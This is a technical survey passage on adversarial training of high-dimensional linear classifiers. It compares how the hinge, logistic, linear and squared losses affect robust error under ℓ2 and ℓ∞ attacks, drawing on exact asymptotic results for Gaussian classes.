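| Limit on the weights | D for an ℓ2 attack | D for an ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights at most W | W | W |
| Euclidean length at most W | W | W√d |
| Each weight at most W | W√d | Wd |

With 784 features, 10,000 examples, W = 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attack adds at most 0.014 under the Euclidean limit and 0.0005 under the limit on the sum. But the limit on the sum rules out most classifiers that spread their weight over many features. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the gap grew with the number of features, and an ℓ1 penalty could reduce it. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri extended these bounds in 2020 to attacks in any ℓp norm, where D again determines the effect of dimension.

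The bound depends on the loss only through its steepest slope, L, and its range, B. Suppose no robust margin can fall below −5. The hinge loss then has L = 1 and B = 6, and the logistic loss has L = 0.99 and B = 5.01, so their bounds are nearly the same. For the exponential loss, L and B are both about 148, which makes its bound far worse, even though gradient descent on robustly separable data converges to the same direction with the exponential and logistic losses.

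The bound also limits the gap in each loss separately, and a hinge loss of 0.5 isn't equivalent to a logistic loss of 0.5, so the bound can't rank the losses by robust error. Choosing between them requires knowing their slopes at the margins that occur in training.

### Exact limits for Gaussian classes

If n is only a few times d, a gap of order √(d/n) is too large to be useful. The alternative is to let n and d grow together with a fixed ratio κ = n/d, the number of examples per feature. In this limit, the errors of the trained classifier tend to fixed numbers, even though the weights never become exact.

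Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive these numbers for convex decreasing losses, as do Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. Both teams use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces a training problem that contains a random n × d matrix with an easier one that contains two random vectors and has the same limiting solution. The easier problem then reduces to an optimization over a few scalars.

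The simplest case has two equally likely classes with means ±μ, independent noise of variance 1 in every feature, and an ℓ2 attack. Let V be the length of μ. Split w into a component of length a along μ and a perpendicular component of length b, and let ℓ = √(a² + b²). On a new example, the robust margin is

M = Va − εℓ + ℓG,

where G is a standard normal variable. Training raises the robust margins of the training examples above this. If M is the robust margin an example would have as a new example, its margin r after training minimizes

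φ(r) + (r − M)²/(2τ)

for some number τ > 0. Write S = (r − M)/τ, which equals −φ′(r), the steepness of the loss at r, wherever φ is smooth. Setting the derivatives of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's scalar objective to zero then gives three equations for a, b and τ, where E denotes an average over G:

- a = κτV E[S]
- b² = κτ² E[S²]
- ℓ = κτ E[S(ε − G)].

They hold when the sample isn't robustly separable and the budget is below √(V² + 1/κ). This threshold is the limiting length of the label-weighted mean u, and training collapses to w = 0 when the budget reaches it.

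The robust error is Φ(ε − Va/ℓ), so only the direction of w matters, and the first two equations determine it:

a/b = V√κ × E[S] / √E[S²].

The loss affects the direction only through the last factor, which measures how unequal the slopes are across the training examples. It is at most 1, and equals 1 when all the slopes are the same. The linear loss has a constant slope, so it gives the best direction of any convex decreasing loss on these data. With other losses, training estimates the mean as well as plain averaging would with only κ(E[S])²/E[S²] examples per feature. The same formula applies to the maximum-margin classifier if S is the weight each example gets in the solution.

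### Comparing the losses

Taheri and colleagues mention the choice of loss as one question that could be studied with their equations, but they use only the hinge loss in their experiments. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi vary the sample ratio, the budget and the attack norm in their figures. None of the papers in this line of work compares the losses fully across sample ratios and budgets.

Solving the equations numerically gives a partial comparison. The table shows the robust error under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 when V = 1. The lowest possible value is 30.9%. The "clean" columns are for training without an attack, and the "robust" columns are for training with an attack budget of 0.5. Where the training data are separable at the training budget, the hinge figure is computed with a tiny Euclidean penalty added to the loss, and the logistic figure is for the limit of gradient descent.

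| Examples per feature | Linear | Logistic, clean | Hinge, clean | Logistic, robust | Hinge, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 37.6% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| 5 | 34.0% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 35.1% | 35.6% |

The robust errors of the hinge and logistic losses never differ by more than a percentage point. Raising the training budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers the robust error by about 4 to 5 points with two or five examples per feature. With robust training, going from one example per feature to five lowers it by 13 to 14 points. The choice between hinge and logistic therefore matters less here than either the budget or the amount of data. The linear loss has a much larger advantage, up to 9 points, but robust training removes most of it at five examples per feature.

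These differences come from the slopes of the losses. With five examples per feature and no attack in training, about 68% of the training examples lie on the flat part of the hinge loss, where the slope is zero. With a training budget of 0.5, this share falls to about 35%. Logistic regression has a milder form of the same problem. When trained without an attack, it finds the direction only as well as averaging 29% of the examples would. With a budget of 0.5, this rises to 70%.

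A penalty on the Euclidean length of w has a similar effect, changing the size of the weights but not the formula for a/b. A strong penalty keeps the robust margins close to zero, where the losses all have nearly the same slope, so the hinge and logistic losses behave much like the linear loss. On these data, a strong enough penalty can therefore erase the effect of the loss.

This ranking depends on the noise being spherical. In the earlier examples with unequal variances, correlated features or an outlier, the linear loss failed because it relies on the mean.

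**Separability.** Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that the sample is almost surely robustly separable when κ is below a threshold and almost surely isn't when κ is above it. The threshold doesn't depend on the loss. For ℓ2 attacks and V = 1, their formula gives a threshold of 3.70 examples per feature without an attack, 1.51 with a budget of 0.5 and 0.72 with a budget of 1. (The general theorem defines the threshold as a minimum, but it should be a maximum, as in the paper's ℓ2 example.)

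Below the threshold, ℓ2 adversarial training leads to the maximum-margin classifier at any budget, so changing the budget doesn't change the clean error. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi state this for the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, although the hinge loss needs the tiny penalty. Above the threshold, their curves show that a larger training budget lowers the clean error. Taheri and colleagues find the same for the hinge loss, and also that a larger training budget always lowers the robust error. The formula for a/b explains both results, because a larger budget makes the slopes more equal. Just below the collapse budget, the direction is almost that of u, and the errors approach those in the linear column.

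**Double descent.** Taheri and colleagues find that the hinge loss has no double descent in this setting. Both errors keep falling as the sample grows, with a sharp drop just after the data stop being separable. They contrast this with linear regression under the squared loss, where double descent does occur. Regression and classification are different tasks, but the loss does seem to be responsible. If the squared loss is fitted to the labels of the two Gaussian classes without an attack, the direction for κ above 1 satisfies

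(a/ℓ)² = V²(1 − 1/κ) / (V² + 1/κ).

For V = 1, the squared loss has a clean error of 28.2% at two examples per feature, rising to 50% as n falls to d. At 0.5 examples per feature, the smallest weights that fit every label exactly have an error of 34%. The maximum-margin classifier has no such peak, with errors of 32.0%, 29.8% and 28.2% at 0.5, 1 and 2 examples per feature. At five examples per feature, the squared loss does better than the other losses, with a clean error of 20.7%, compared with 22.1% for logistic regression and 22.8% for the hinge loss.

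### Attacks in the ℓ∞ norm

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the robust error also depends on the sum of absolute weights, which grows like √d for weights of fixed Euclidean length. Both papers therefore use a budget of ε₀/√d, where ε₀ stays fixed as d grows. The equations have more unknowns because they depend on the distribution of the mean's coordinates as well as the mean's length. The loss enters in the same way, through r.

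Taheri and colleagues test their predictions with the hinge loss, 200 features, a small ridge penalty and 20 runs per setting. The robust error approaches its lowest possible value as the sample grows. With test budgets ε₀ of 0.5 and 0.9, the best training budget is usually larger than the test budget, and it shrinks with more data.

The linear loss gives a simple explanation for this pattern. Suppose each coordinate of μ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, as in these experiments. The sample mean uⱼ then overestimates the true mean on average, and the best estimate of μⱼ is uⱼ/(1 + d/n). The best weights soft-threshold this estimate by the test budget ε. They have the same direction as the result of soft-thresholding uⱼ itself by

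ε(1 + d/n),

so this is the best training budget for the linear loss with a Euclidean limit. It is above ε in any finite sample and tends to ε as n/d grows. With two examples per feature and a test budget of ε₀ = 0.5, the best training budget is 0.75. But it reduces the robust error only from 32.0% to 31.8%, so tuning the budget this way is hardly worth the effort here.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compare adversarial training with linear discriminant analysis, which on spherical classes uses u as the weight vector. Under ℓ2 attacks, discriminant analysis necessarily has the lower robust error, because u is also the direction the linear loss selects, but the difference is usually small. Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training does better once the budget exceeds a value that depends on the sample ratio.

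That result isn't evidence against the linear loss, because discriminant analysis leaves out the soft threshold. In the example above, the robust error is 32.0% with soft-thresholding and 33.8% with plain u.

The paper finds that the robust accuracy of discriminant analysis under ℓ1 attacks tends to zero as the number of features d grows, because the damage depends on the largest weight. The decline is slow because the largest weight is only about √(2 ln d) times the typical weight, or about 3.5 times for 400 features.

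The clean error depends on the training budget in a more complicated way under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks than under ℓ2. In simulations by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, with 400 features and 100 runs per point, the clean error rises with the budget while the data are separable, falls once they no longer are, and eventually rises again. The budget at which the second rise begins depends on the sample ratio.

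Taheri and colleagues also consider Gaussian inputs labeled by the sign of a fixed linear function. With the hinge loss, adversarial training doesn't noticeably change the robust error on these inputs, while more data lowers it considerably. In another test, they replace the Gaussian noise around the class means with noise that is always +1 or −1. The errors still match the formulas for Gaussian noise, which suggests that the results don't depend on the noise's exact distribution.

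### Penalties, attack geometry and training dynamics

Later papers focus mostly on how the attack interacts with the penalty and the features, and less on the loss. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) derives exact limits for convex, non-increasing losses on data with several groups of features, which differ in how much they help clean accuracy and how easily an attacker can exploit them. The paper compares these groups rather than losses, and finds that some directions can be defended without losing accuracy.

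*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) compares penalties based on different norms and finds that, when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack budget grows. The table of values for D suggests why. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a Euclidean penalty still allows the sum of absolute weights to grow with √d, while an ℓ1 penalty controls it directly. Changing from the hinge to the logistic loss does not limit this growth.

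**Attacks that preserve the true score.** An attacker with a large budget may change an input so much that its correct label should change too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) excludes such cases. It assumes that a true weight vector w⋆ determines the label probabilities, and calls an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score w⋆·x unchanged. The perturbation must therefore be perpendicular to w⋆.

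Under an ℓ2 attack, this restriction multiplies the most the attacker can lower the margin by the sine of the angle between w and w⋆. If the cosine is 0.9, the sine is about 0.44, so a consistent attack with a budget of 0.5 can lower the margin only as much as an unrestricted attack with a budget of about 0.22. For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that the robust error under consistent attacks equals the ordinary robust error at the reduced budget.

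This result holds for any linear classifier, whatever loss produced it. Under ℓ2 attacks, the loss again matters only through the direction of w, but a better direction now reduces both ordinary mistakes and the effect of an attack. For other attack norms, the distance from w to the line through w⋆, measured in the dual norm, replaces the length of the perpendicular component. The dual norm of w bounds this distance from above, so Vilucchio and colleagues recommend penalizing that norm.

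**One pass through the data.** The exact limits so far describe a fully trained classifier. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, instead follows stochastic gradient descent under an ℓ2 attack, using a fresh example at each step, so the number of steps equals the sample size. As d grows, the adversarial risk during training follows a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations. The framework covers several losses, including least squares and binary logistic regression, but the paper gives its most detailed results for least squares and doesn't rank the losses.

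For squared loss with Gaussian data, the earlier formula for the average worst-case loss shows what the attack does to each step. Let Q be the average squared error without an attack and ρ = ‖w‖₂/√Q. The gradient of the worst-case loss is

(1 + √(2/π) ερ) ∇Q + 2(√(2/π) ε/ρ + ε²) w.

The attack therefore acts like a larger learning rate combined with a ridge penalty, and both change during training as ρ changes. Sabelli identifies this ratio as governing the dynamics. If it converges, the weights tend to the solution of a ridge regression. Sabelli also shows that, even without label noise, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step moves closer to the minimizer, whereas ordinary least squares does have such a rate.

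The learning rate matters for every loss because each step adds noise proportional to the square of the loss's slope on the example it uses. In Sabelli's equations, the average squared slope determines how much noise accumulates, much as E[S²] does for the fully trained classifier. A loss with a few very steep slopes, such as the exponential, therefore needs smaller steps than one whose slopes are nearly equal.
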